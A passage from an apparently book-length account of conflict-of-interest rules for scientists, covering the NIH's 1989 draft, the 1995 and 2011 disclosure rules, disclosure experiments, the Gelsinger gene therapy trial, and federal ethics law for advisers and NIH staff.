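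The draft came out on 15 September as NIH's *Request for Comment on Proposed Guidelines for Policies on Conflict of Interest* (1989). It covered investigators, consultants and anyone else with a critical influence on research funded by the NIH or by the government's drug abuse and mental health agency, along with their spouses and dependent children. Its main terms were:

- Nobody covered could hold shares or options in "any company that would be affected by the outcome of the research", or in one whose product the research was evaluating.
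- Blind trusts and diversified mutual funds were exempt. A university could also grant a waiver for holdings too small to influence the research, but had to tell the NIH.
- Researchers testing a company's product could not take fees or a management post from that company.
- Researchers could not share results with a company in which they had a conflict until the results were public.
- Everyone covered had to disclose all their financial interests and outside professional activities to the university each year.

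The ban on shares would have applied to Tseng if he had held an NIH grant for the ointment study. But it would also have covered much more than clinical trials. A biologist studying how cells divide might produce a result that affected dozens of drug companies, and could hardly know in advance which ones.

Janet Newburgh, an NIH official, said the agency planned to apply the ban only to shares in companies whose products a researcher was testing, according to Multinational Monitor's *Corrupting Science* (1989). The draft did not contain this limit, though it would have been sensible, and universities had to respond to the draft as written. The magazine, which campaigned against corporate influence, also called the guidelines voluntary. This is doubtful, since a university that signed a grant application would have certified that it had such a policy, and the draft warned that failure to comply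 could affect the university's funding.

### Objections and withdrawal

Wyngaarden, who had left the NIH six weeks before the draft came out, was "astounded" by it. He told Mervis, in *NIH Rebuffed, Rethinks New Ethics Regulations*, that he had expected guidelines for university scientists running clinical trials. Almost all the leading research universities filed objections, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's vice president for research called the draft "flawed beyond redemption". Dozens of small biotechnology companies and several large drug companies also objected. One executive thought the guidelines would "just hand the entire biotechnology field to the Japanese".

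The strongest objection was that professors need a financial stake to do the work of turning a discovery into a product. This is partly true, especially for a founder whose company has little cash to pay anyone. But it is a reason to let the inventor own shares in the company, not to let the inventor also run the publicly funded trial of the product. A university could have kept the incentive by having someone else do the testing.

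Leonard Minsky, who ran a group that favoured strict rules, suspected that the NIH had made the draft extreme so that the universities would kill it. An aide to Weiss thought the theory fitted how the NIH had handled the issue. Katherine Bick, the official in charge of the draft, replied that the NIH was "not so Machiavellian". Wyngaarden's surprise also suggests confusion more than a plan, at least one made while he was director.

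The comment period closed on 15 December. Two weeks later Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, scrapped the guidelines because they might impose burdens that were "unnecessary or counterproductive". The NIH had received more than 600 comments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflict Rules for Scientists Are Scrapped* (1989), or more than 700, according to BioWorld. Sullivan asked the NIH for new options and said any replacement would go through the formal regulatory process. The universities had defeated the strict guidelines, but they would eventually become subject to a binding regulation.

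The rule took more than five years. The second draft already relied on universities to set the limits and enforce them. In March 1991 White House officials said the administration was unlikely to support anything beyond disclosure (Mervis, 1991, *NIH Guidelines Could Face a Veto From White House*). Korn, who sympathised with the universities, describes the talks as heated and says that academic leaders fought to make the rule as unintrusive as possible. Since the Second World War, universities had overseen how their scientists did federally funded research, and the government had mostly checked spending. A ban on shares would have broken with that arrangement, but requiring universities to run a disclosure system fitted it fairly well.

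### The 1995 rule, step by step

The final version, NIH's *Objectivity in Research* (1995), took effect on 1 October 1995 as Subpart F of Part 50 in title 42 of the federal regulations. The National Science Foundation adopted an almost identical policy. The process had six steps:

1. Who reports. The principal investigator and anyone else responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of the research had to report, and had to include the interests of a spouse and dependent children.
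2. To whom. They reported to an official chosen by the university, by the time the grant application went in. They updated the report every year or whenever they acquired a new interest.
3. What they report. They listed each significant financial interest that the research would reasonably appear to affect. Shares were significant if they were worth more than $10,000 or amounted to more than 5% of the company. Fees and other payments were significant if the researcher expected more than $10,000 over the next year.
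4. Review. The official decided whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the design, conduct or reporting of the research. If so, it was a conflict of interest.
5. Action. The university had to manage, reduce or eliminate the conflict before it spent any of the grant. It could choose public disclosure, an independent monitor, a change to the research plan, recusal or divestment, among other measures.
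6. What reached the government. The university told the funding agency that a conflict existed and that it had dealt with it. It did not have to name the company or describe the interest. The government could ask for more, but would keep the details confidential as far as the law allowed.

The rule required every researcher with a significant interest only to disclose it to the university, which chose among the stronger safeguards. A researcher could keep a $5 million stake if the university thought a monitor was enough.

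The 1994 draft of the rule had set the threshold at $5,000. The government doubled it after many commenters called it too low and said that, in the experience of universities including California's state universities, interests of up to $10,000 caused no concern. Korn says the two sides set the figures "entirely arbitrarily". That seems slightly unfair, since California's professors had been reporting much smaller holdings in their sponsors for years and their universities had at least seen such cases. But a fixed threshold can't account for whether the money matters to a particular person.

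The government expected universities to review about 20,000 disclosures a year and report no more than 200 conflicts, or 1%. It expected at most five cases in which a researcher who broke the university's policy had biased the research, and called even that figure generous. Krimsky complained that the rule gave universities no incentive to prohibit conflicts and no standards to meet, so policies varied from one university to another. Universities could also own shares themselves, as Harvard nearly did in 1980, and the rule did not cover those holdings.

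### What changed in 2011

Pressure for a stricter rule grew after Jesse Gelsinger, a teenage volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and again when a congressional investigation in 2008 and 2009 publicised the company income of several prominent medical researchers. In August 2011 the government issued a revised rule that lowered the reporting threshold for listed companies to $5,000 and made researchers report any equity in a private company.

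The 2011 rule required researchers to report every significant financial interest related to their work for the university, and a university official decided which ones were relevant to a particular grant. Under the 1995 rule, researchers had reported only the interests they themselves judged relevant, which was a weakness because people may not notice their own conflicts.

Universities also had to write a management plan for each conflict and check that the researcher followed it. If they discovered a conflict late, they had 120 days to review whether it had biased the research. Their reports to the government now had to name the company and describe the interest. ProPublica's *Dollars for Profs*, a public database, includes the reports the NIH received from 2012 to 2019. One entry, for a scientist at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, Tseng's old hospital, names a private company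 he founded and lists his equity as the reason for the report.

The public can see some of this too. A university must post certain details, including the researcher's name, the company, the type of interest and its approximate value, on a website or supply them within five business days of a request. But the requirement covers only senior researchers on a funded project, and only interests that the university has judged to be a conflict.

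Suppose a professor applies for an NIH grant to study a protein. She owns $8,000 of shares in a listed drug company that the results could affect, and a 1% stake, worth $5,000, in a private start-up. She has no other ties to either company.

| | 1989 proposal | 1995 rule | 2011 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 of shares in a listed company | Barred, unless the university judges them too small to matter | No report, because they are below $10,000 and far below 5% | Report to the university, because they exceed $5,000 |
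| 1% of a start-up, worth $5,000 | Barred, with the same exception | No report, for the same reasons | Report to the university, whatever the value |

Reporting the shares does not mean she has to sell them. The official may well decide that $8,000 could not significantly affect the research, and then neither the NIH nor the public hears about the shares.

The start-up stake deserves more attention, although it is worth less today. If the company grows to $100 million and she still owns 1%, her $5,000 stake will be worth $1 million. The 1995 rule would have required her to disclose the stake only once its value passed $10,000, and by then she might have finished the research that made the company valuable.

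The 2011 rule also adds income and shares together for a listed company. Under the 1995 rule, the professor could have taken a $9,000 consulting fee from the drug company on top of the shares, for a total interest of $17,000, without reporting either.

The lower limit applies only to grants from the Public Health Service agencies, including the NIH. For other research, the University of Pittsburgh's *What is a Significant Financial Interest?* sets the limit for a listed company at $10,000. A professor there might have to report the $8,000 in shares for one project and not for another, although her financial incentive would be the same in both. Pittsburgh asks about any equity in a private company, whoever funds the research.

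The stricter rule has not obviously uncovered more serious conflicts. According to The Hastings Center's *Conflict of Interest in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice*, the Association of American Medical Colleges, which opposed the rule, found that disclosures and the cost of handling them rose substantially after 2011, but that the number of interests universities reported to the NIH did not. Perhaps the additional interests were mostly harmless, or perhaps universities were lenient in judging their own staff; the figures are consistent with either explanation.

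The thresholds have not changed since, even though a 2025 presidential order on "gold standard science" lists freedom from conflicts of interest among its nine principles. The NIH published its plan for following the order in *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), but the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the $5,000 limit and the rule on private equity in the summer of 2026.

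Two developments in 2026 could still affect the rule. The NIH asked for ideas on reducing paperwork for its grant holders, with comments due by 8 December. The White House budget office proposed changes to federal grant administration. Cobb's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026) describes the proposal as turning guidance into binding regulation and leaving agencies less flexibility. The proposal was blocked until 11 December, according to The Academy's *Academy Update* (2026). Any effect on the conflict of interest rule would probably be indirect, because the proposal targets title 2 of the federal regulations and the rule is in title 42.

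### Whether disclosure improves advice

Disclosure is much more common than in 1992, when virtually no articles in Krimsky's sample disclosed their authors' ties, but it is still often incomplete. A 2018 study of 344 cancer researchers found that 32% had not fully disclosed their industry payments in articles in major journals, the Hastings Center reports.

Honest disclosure may even make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars and paid them more for accurate answers. These estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined the jar closely and knew a range that contained its value.

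The researchers varied how they paid the advisers and what the estimators knew about it:

- Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Their suggestions averaged about $16.50.
- Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this. Their suggestions averaged about $20.
- The rest also earned more when the estimator guessed high, but the estimator knew. Their suggestions averaged about $24.

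Disclosure therefore roughly doubled the exaggeration, from about $3.50 to about $7.50 above the suggestions of advisers without a conflict. The estimators became more sceptical, and their average guess rose by only a little over $1 when the advice rose by $4. But they did not discount the advice enough, and they earned less than the estimators who did not know about the conflict.

The researchers suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, while others may have felt freer to exaggerate because the estimator had been warned. A scientist testifying about a hazard could react in either way without intending to mislead anyone. Korn cites Loewenstein's view that people are often unaware of their own biases. A scientist who has declared some shares may also feel that the matter is settled.

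The same three researchers found the effect again with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that people trusted advisers less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

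Other experiments are more favorable to disclosure. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters stated their result in the title of their paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. Scientists can usually decide whether to buy shares in a listed company, so a disclosure rule may prevent some conflicts from arising. It would have less effect on founders, whose stake is often the reason they are in the business.

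None of these experiments closely matches a safety committee. The advisers in the coin experiment were students with no reputation to lose, and each estimator heard from only one of them. A scientist who exaggerates in front of other experts may be contradicted, and Congress can call several witnesses. But the estimators knew the conflicted advisers wanted a high number, while a member of Congress may not know which way a witness's shares might bias the advice.

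The experiments also apply more to journals and hearings than to the federal rule. The estimators could only discount what they heard, whereas a university that receives a disclosure can appoint a monitor, take the researcher off the project or require the researcher to sell the shares. Whatever its faults, disclosure to someone who can act on it is a stronger safeguard than a disclosure statement at the end of an article.

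### Research but not advice

The federal rule protects the design, conduct and reporting of funded research. It does not require a university to ask whether a professor's shares might affect her advice to a government about a hazard, and it does not apply to scientists without grants from the agencies it covers. Under both versions of the rule, income from serving on a government advisory committee does not count as a significant financial interest. That exclusion makes sense if the aim is to find company money, but it also shows that its drafters saw advising the government as a harmless side activity.

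Had the 2011 rule been in force in 1980, it would have helped the Supreme Court only by luck. If Walter Gilbert had held an NIH grant, he would have had to report his stake in Biogen, then a private company, to Harvard. A clerk at the Court could have requested the details only if Harvard had decided that the stake could significantly affect the research under that grant. His remark to the Los Angeles Times would have had no bearing on that decision.

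The Hastings Center describes a 2014 study of newspaper coverage of the 2009–2010 H1N1 flu pandemic. The study found that academics with ties to makers of pandemic drugs rated the danger markedly higher than academics without such ties. As with the studies of engineered crops, selection could explain the correlation. The drug makers stood to gain from alarm because they sold the treatments, whereas most biotechnology firms in the recombinant DNA debate had stood to gain from reassurance. A reader who knew only that an expert had "industry ties" could therefore have adjusted for bias in the wrong direction.

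## A death in a gene therapy trial led by a shareholder

The 1995 federal rule let universities manage a conflict of interest instead of removing it. A few months before the rule took effect, the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) had let James Wilson, one of the world's leading gene therapy researchers, keep a large stake in a company with rights to his discoveries, subject to conditions. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in a trial that Wilson sponsored. Regulators had relied on Wilson, a shareholder, and his team to tell them how dangerous the treatment was.

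### Genovo's shareholders and Penn's conditions

Wilson helped found the company, Genovo, in 1992 and moved to Penn the next year to direct its Institute for Human Gene Therapy. By 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000), Penn's student newspaper, reported that Genovo provided 20% of the institute's funding. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of Genovo, and Penn held 3.2%.

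The Wall Street Journal reported those two percentages, and Penn's internal documents also show that James Wilson's stake was large. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), by the law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson, draws on these documents, which the Gelsinger family's lawyers obtained from a whistleblower. A December 1994 memorandum listed the shares James Wilson would hold and the terms on which Biogen, the company Walter Gilbert helped to found, bought into Genovo. Judging by the documents, his stake was worth between $28.5 million and $33 million.

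Penn's conflict of interest committee took the case seriously. In February 1995 its members asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. The draft minutes also recorded a question about how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died, which the final minutes left out. That summer Penn approved the arrangement on several conditions:

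- Wilson's shares carried no votes.
- He could not sit on Genovo's scientific advisory board.
- He gave up the inventor's share of equity and royalties that he would otherwise have received.

These conditions mainly limited what Wilson could do at Genovo. His non-voting shares would still rise in value if the company did well, so he kept most of his financial incentive when he made decisions about a trial. Penn was also badly placed to judge him, because it owned shares in the same company and the medical school dean who had recruited him held patents related to gene therapy.

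### What the volunteers read

The trial tested a treatment for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a genetic disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the body. The researchers put a working copy of the gene into a disabled adenovirus, a type of cold virus, and infused it into the artery that supplies the liver. They were testing safety by giving six small groups successively higher doses, and did not expect the volunteers to benefit. Gelsinger had a mild form of the disorder, which diet and drugs generally controlled. On 13 September 1999 he became the second person to receive the highest dose. His immune system reacted severely to the virus, and he died four days later.

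The consent form warned that the virus could inflame the liver and that this might be life-threatening. It also stated that Penn, Wilson and Genovo "have a financial interest in a successful outcome", a disclosure that was highly unusual at the time. But it gave no amounts, so a volunteer could not tell whether Wilson owned $5,000 of shares or $30 million. The amount and type of interest might have mattered to some volunteers. Fretwell Wilson cites a survey in which potential volunteers found it much more troubling for researchers to hold equity than to be paid for each participant.

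The most serious omissions from the consent form concerned harm to monkeys. In 1995 the RAC had reviewed a version which disclosed that monkeys had died after a high dose of a similar virus, but the version Gelsinger received did not mention those deaths. In October 1998 a monkey that had received the trial's own virus developed a dangerous clotting disorder within two days, and the researchers had to put down two others that had received related viruses. The team never added this risk to the form, according to the *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), a letter to Wilson from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wilson had already conceded that the form should have included it.

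The team had some reason for confidence. The highest dose in the trial was 17 times lower than the dose of an earlier version of the virus that had killed monkeys, and monkeys that received Gelsinger's dose had shown only minor liver damage. These results might have justified going ahead with the trial, but volunteers needed the information to decide for themselves.

### What the RAC and the FDA reviewed

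The RAC, which then had to approve gene therapy trials, passed this one in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Some members objected to exposing people with mild disease to the risk, and to infusing so much virus directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. The FDA later asked them to switch back to the liver's blood supply, and nobody told the RAC.

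The researchers had chosen adults because adults could consent for themselves, whereas the parents of a dying newborn might feel they had no choice. Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist who recommended this, was a member of Wilson's department. An outside panel that Penn appointed after the death thought an ethicist in that position could not give independent advice. Caplan's view was the conventional one, so he might well have given the same advice from another department. But his case shows that an adviser can lack independence without owning shares.

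The FDA alleged that the team had broken the trial's rules in several ways:

- Stopping. The protocol, the trial's written plan, required a halt if any volunteer had a serious reaction. The team continued after two volunteers had serious rises in liver enzymes.
- Eligibility. One man, apparently Gelsinger, had ammonia levels of 114 and 91 micromoles in the days before his infusion, when the limit was 70. Wilson had also agreed that a man could only be the third person in each dose group, and Gelsinger was the second in his.
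- Reporting. Five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson wrote to one of the boards overseeing the trial that there had been no serious adverse effects and that "all participants have remained well". The FDA counted serious reactions in six volunteers over the previous year.
- Testing. The team skipped some of the blood tests that the protocol required.

Wilson contested many of these allegations. The FDA itself acknowledged in its *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) that he had discussed some of the serious reactions with the agency, which had then let him enrol more people.

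### The settlement and the sale of Genovo

The FDA shut down all the institute's clinical trials in January 2000. Gelsinger's family sued that September, and the parties settled within two months for an undisclosed sum.

The Justice Department settled its case in February 2005. It had alleged that the researchers and their institutions made false statements to the NIH, the FDA and the review boards, and failed to obtain proper consent. Penn agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of Wilson's collaborators worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, had to take training and work under monitors, and agreed to write an article about the lessons of the case. None of the parties admitted the allegations, according to the government's announcement in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *U.S.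 Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005). In *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009), Fretwell Wilson doubted that the terms reflected only the merits, and pointed to the "crushing power" of federal false claims investigations.

Genovo's shareholders had been paid long before that. In August 2000, eleven months after the death, Targeted Genetics of Seattle agreed to buy the company. Wilson was to receive shares worth about $13.5 million. Penn was to receive shares worth about $1.4 million, nearly three times what it later paid the government. Targeted Genetics' share price then collapsed, so both may have ended up with much less. Wilson maintains that he made far less than $13.5 million, and said he had no role in the decision to sell.

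### Whether the shares influenced the trial

The financial interest and at least some of the failures are well documented, but no investigation found that the interest caused the failures. Korn points out that neither the FDA nor Penn's outside panel established a direct link, and The Hastings Center says nobody has shown a causal one. Wilson denied in 1999 that money had influenced any clinical decision.

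The lack of a finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government mainly investigated whether the team had broken rules, not why. None of the five charges in the FDA's 2002 notice concerns money, and the Justice Department's announcement does not mention Genovo. Fretwell Wilson thinks a link in such cases will probably never be proved unless the researcher confesses.

A shareholder could have a financial reason to continue the trial even though a death could ruin the company, which gave them a strong reason to avoid one. In an invented example, a stake is worth $20 million, halting the trial would cut its value by 10%, and continuing carries a 1% chance of a death that would make the stake worthless. Halting would cost the shareholder $2 million, while continuing would cost an expected $200,000.

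The failures have more than one possible explanation. The missing warnings and reassuring reports made it easier to continue the trial, as one would expect if money influenced the researchers. But scientists who were eager to succeed, or convinced that the treatment was safe, might have made the same mistakes, and the skipped blood tests look more like disorganisation than greed. Poor reporting was also common in other gene therapy trials. After the government reminded researchers in the field of their reporting duties, the NIH received nearly 700 reports of adverse events, including deaths that had occurred before Gelsinger's.

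Wilson's dealings with the press made people more suspicious. The Washington Post reported that he twice told its reporters Genovo had no interest in the experiment, although the consent form said otherwise. The reporters then found that he had described the disorder as ideal for testing a liver treatment that could work for many diseases. Wilson blamed a miscommunication. Jesse's father, Paul Gelsinger, at first defended the researchers. In *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009), he wrote that he changed his mind once he understood the extent of Wilson's financial ties and how far the team had misled Jesse about the risks and benefits.

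Fretwell Wilson concludes that stricter limits on equity would not have made a difference in this trial, and that a large stake should instead oblige the university to keep reviewing a trial after approving it. Some leading institutions already reviewed approved trials at random. Reviewers inside Penn could have noticed that the monkey deaths had disappeared from the consent form. That seems right, but Penn could have required both monitoring and divestment. Because the university had its own stake, reviewers who worked for it would also have had a conflict of interest.

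### Wilson's later account

In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009) accepted full responsibility for the trial's problems. He wrote that several of the government's allegations "indeed had merit" and called the failures inexcusable, but insisted that the team never meant to mislead anyone. He said the researchers had divided the work among three scientists partly to manage their conflicts of interest. Steven Raper, a surgeon, looked after the patients, and Mark Batshaw, an expert on the disorder, led the grant. But Wilson sponsored the trial and had signed an FDA form making him responsible for its conduct.

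He came to think this was not enough. According to Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), he advised researchers to avoid situations that might create financial conflicts, and argued that scientists who develop a therapy should not test it in people. He also said he would not have gone ahead with the study if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

### The standards of 2000 and 2001

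Penn's outside panel said in its April 2000 report that equity held by an investigator or the university might be "ill advised" in a clinical trial, even if the equity had no practical effect. The panel contrasted new therapies with ventures such as computer technology, which it said involved no responsibility for patients.

The American Society of Gene Therapy also responded in 2000, adopting a policy against investigators holding equity if they were responsible for a trial. Whether the policy would have covered Wilson depends on what "responsible" means. Penn said he had no part in recruiting volunteers, obtaining their consent or treating them, but the FDA held him responsible for every aspect of the study.

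The Association of American Medical Colleges went further in December 2001. Its task force, chaired by William Danforth, who had led Penn's outside panel, set out a presumption that anyone with a significant financial interest in research on human subjects should not conduct it. Researchers could overcome the presumption by showing "compelling circumstances", which the task force did not define. Korn, who oversaw the project, thought an exception should require that nobody else could do the research as safely and effectively. An inventor might pass that test if, for example, a device needed a surgical technique that only the inventor had mastered.

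The report was only guidance, but Korn says many medical schools based their policies on it. Penn adopted a similar presumption, and the 2003 version covered any equity in a private company and more than $10,000 in a listed one. In October 2002 the association published a second report, on universities' own financial interests. Penn would still have had its 3.2% stake in Genovo even if a professor had sold their shares.

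### Harvard Medical School's limits

The 2019 version of Harvard Medical School's *Policy on Conflicts of Interest and Commitment* shows how such a presumption works in practice. For clinical research on a company's technology, it sets these limits:

- A researcher may receive up to $25,000 a year in income from the company.
- A researcher may own up to $50,000 of shares if the company is listed, provided the shares were not payment for the research.
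- Any equity in a private company is presumed to be prohibited.
- The limits apply from before the research begins until six months after the last volunteer finishes or until the first publication, whichever is later. Leaving the project early does not end them.

A researcher can ask a committee for an exception but must show a "compelling justification" consistent with the volunteers' rights and welfare. The committee considers, among other things, why that person needs to be involved and how well safeguards are likely to work. A company director cannot take part at all.

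The Harvard limit on listed shares is five times Penn's 2003 limit and ten times the federal reporting threshold. A professor with $40,000 of shares in a listed company might have to report them under the federal rule but could still run a trial of the company's drug. Harvard's policy is much stricter about private companies like Genovo. It would have required Wilson to sell his shares before the first infusion, stay out of the research or persuade the committee to make an exception.

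Wilson continued to hold equity in gene therapy companies. Penn reported his stake in a private company, ReGenX, to the NIH in connection with a gene therapy project, according to ProPublica. In 2022 a start-up he had co-founded raised $65 million to test a new treatment in babies for the disorder Gelsinger had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Harvard's clinical research rule would allow a scientist to own part of such a company as long as other people did the clinical research.

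## Bans and waivers for federal scientists and advisers

Scientists who advise the US government are subject to section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, which makes it a crime for them to work on government matters that affect their own finances. This law is harsher than Harvard Medical School's limits, which apply to researchers who test a treatment, and the federal disclosure rule, which applies to researchers with grants.

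### What section 208 forbids

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) bars anyone in the executive branch from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking part, so a scientist can break the law without the power to decide. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an employer or a prospective employer count as the person's own. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

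Section 208, which Congress passed in 1962, explicitly included special government employees, the temporary or part-time advisers who serve at most 130 days in a year. A RAC member with that status would therefore have been subject to it in 1976. Krimsky and Schwab, however, write that federal conflict of interest rules did not cover scientists on advisory committees until 1972.

The law applies only to a "particular matter." According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), such a matter must focus on specific people or companies, or on a distinct class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants qualifies, but a safety rule for every employer in the country does not. By this test, safety guidelines for laboratories that use recombinant DNA would probably qualify, while advice on how much the government should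 spend on science would not.

The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the person's finances. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the law, notes in its guide *18 U.S.C. § 208* that someone with a large holding may have only a small interest in a matter if it can hardly change the holding's value.

The law itself sets no minimum amount, so the office has exempted small holdings. The 2009 regulations had these limits, which include shares owned by a spouse and minor children:

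| The matter | Shares the adviser could own and still take part |
|---|---|
| A decision about a specific company, such as approval of its drug | Up to $15,000 in the companies involved |
| The same decision, when the adviser owns shares in a rival it would affect | Up to $25,000 in all affected companies |
| A rule for a whole industry | Up to $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in total |

The first limit was $5,000 until 2002, when the Office of Government Ethics raised it to $15,000 (*67 FR 12443*). All three exemptions cover only shares in listed companies, so a scientist who has just founded a private company gets no exemption, even if the shares are worth $100.

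### Two kinds of waiver

An adviser who owns too much can stay out of the matter, sell the shares or ask for a waiver.

Any federal employee can ask for a waiver because their financial interest is too small to matter. To grant one, the official who appointed the employee must decide in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their service. The official can consider what the shares are worth, how much of the employee's wealth they make up, and how much discretion the job involves. Statements about the employee's good character do not count. The White House later gave such waivers to David Sacks, its adviser on AI.

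In 1989 Congress added another kind of waiver, only for special government employees on advisory committees. The official granting it certifies that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. The official does not have to find the person's shares harmless, so they can be worth a great deal. He or she can consider how unusual the person's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find someone similar without a conflict.

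This second test writes into law an argument from the recombinant DNA debate, that a government sometimes needs experts with company ties because they know the most. Its weakness is that the official who judges the need may also be the one who wants the expert on the committee. Officials are supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics when practicable. Anyone can request a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency may withhold some details.

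### Special government employees and their committees

Special government employees must follow most of the ethics rules, but sometimes in a less restrictive form, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). For example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine can sit on a committee that drafts standards for trials of such vaccines, because the standards affect the company only as one of many companies.

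That exemption covers the chemist's job but not any shares in the company. The regulations give the example of an engineer who advises the Defense Department on missiles and owns $20,000 of stock in a contractor that employs him. He needs a waiver unless his stock falls within one of the limits for small holdings. The government treats equity as a more serious conflict than a salary. This makes sense if a rule would affect the share price but not the salary, though an employee may also worry about what the boss will think of the advice.

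The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view and most of its meetings to be open to the public. Scientists whom companies chose for their views will keep those views after they sell their shares, so balance helps where section 208 cannot. But the act does not make members publish what they own, and it does not apply to someone who advises alone.

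Some committees also include people who openly represent an interest. On an FDA panel that reviews medical devices, the industry's representative may work for a competitor of the applicant and own its stock. A consumer representative with $30,000 of the applicant's stock would need a waiver. There is a reasonable case for this difference, because neither of them votes and everyone knows that the industry representative speaks for industry.

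### The tax on selling

Divestment can be expensive because a founder who sells shares usually owes capital gains tax on nearly the whole price. Under *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, a regular federal employee can defer the tax by obtaining a certificate of divestiture before selling and putting the money into permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or a diversified fund, within 60 days. The tax is then due only when the employee sells those investments.

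At a tax rate of 20%, a scientist who paid $10,000 for shares now worth $1,010,000 would owe $200,000 in tax on selling them. A regular employee who reinvests all the money can defer the whole tax bill, perhaps for decades, but the law excludes special government employees from this deferral.

The exclusion is understandable, since otherwise a wealthy investor could defer a large tax bill by serving on a committee for a few days. But it also gives a professor who advises for ten days a year a strong reason to prefer recusal or a waiver to selling shares. These part-time advisers are also the most likely to own founders' shares.

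### The NIH's ban of February 2005

The NIH tried a stricter approach with its own staff. In December 2003 David Willman of the Los Angeles Times reported that senior NIH scientists had taken consulting fees and stock options from drug and biotechnology companies, some worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The NIH had lifted its limits on such income in 1995, the same year the government imposed a disclosure rule on universities. By Willman's count, more than 94% of the agency's best-paid employees did not have to make their consulting income public.

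Congress held hearings, and the NIH reviewed 81 of its scientists. It found in 2005 that 44 had broken its rules, for example by failing to get approval or report payments. Trey Sunderland, an Alzheimer's researcher at the agency, pleaded guilty in 2006 to a criminal conflict of interest over about $285,000 in payments from Pfizer.

The NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued new rules that took effect on 3 February 2005. HHS's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005) banned all NIH employees from consulting for drug, biotechnology and medical device companies, and from most outside work for hospitals, insurers and universities with NIH grants. Employees who had to file financial disclosure reports, about 6,000 people according to California Healthline's *Zerhouni Announces Revised Ethics Rules for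 Agency Employees*, could not own any shares in companies that the NIH's work substantially affected. Other employees could own up to $15,000 of shares in each of these companies.

Hooper (2005) called the restrictions "heavy-duty tarnish remover" in *The New Signals On Outside Activities and Prizes*, an article for the agency's scientists. She pointed out that the department still wanted the scientists to take part in scholarly exchanges.

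Within the department, the FDA, which decides whether companies can sell their drugs, already had a ban on shares for employees who filed disclosure reports. HHS loosened that ban in the same document, so that new employees could keep shares an earlier employer had given them as a benefit. It cited a 2004 report in which the National Academy of Sciences warned that forcing scientists to sell such shares could make them harder to recruit. Employees who kept shares would still have to stay out of matters that affected those companies.

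The case for a ban was weaker at the NIH. Most of its employees do not regulate companies, and the worst abuses involved consulting fees and payments that scientists had failed to report. Better enforcement of the old rules might have dealt with much of this misconduct.

### Protests and the final rule

HHS received more than 1,400 comments, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees and another 70 from their relatives. Critics far outnumbered supporters, and many of them thought it unfair to apply the same limits to all staff, whatever their duties, and to their spouses and children. A group of NIH researchers called the Assembly of Scientists proposed sorting employees into categories, with the strictest limits for those whose work carried the greatest risk of a conflict.

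The department accepted part of that argument. HHS's final *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2005), published on 31 August, made these changes:

| | February 2005 | August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for drug and biotechnology companies | Banned for all employees | Still banned |
| Shares owned by senior officials | None allowed | Up to $15,000 per company |
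| Shares owned by other employees who file disclosure reports | None allowed | No fixed limit, but they must report them |
| Shares owned by everyone else | Up to $15,000 per company | No fixed limit |

Under the final rule, only about 200 senior employees and their families had to sell shares, according to MDedge, and they had until 30 January 2006. The rule also let scientists teach a class in a regular university course and serve on boards that monitor the safety of clinical trials. Section 208 still applied to everyone, so a researcher who kept $40,000 of a company's stock would usually have to stay out of decisions about that company.

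This compromise seems sensible. A laboratory technician's shares are unlikely to affect anything, while an institute director with a large portfolio might have to withdraw from so many decisions that someone else would have to do much of the job.

### Did scientists leave?

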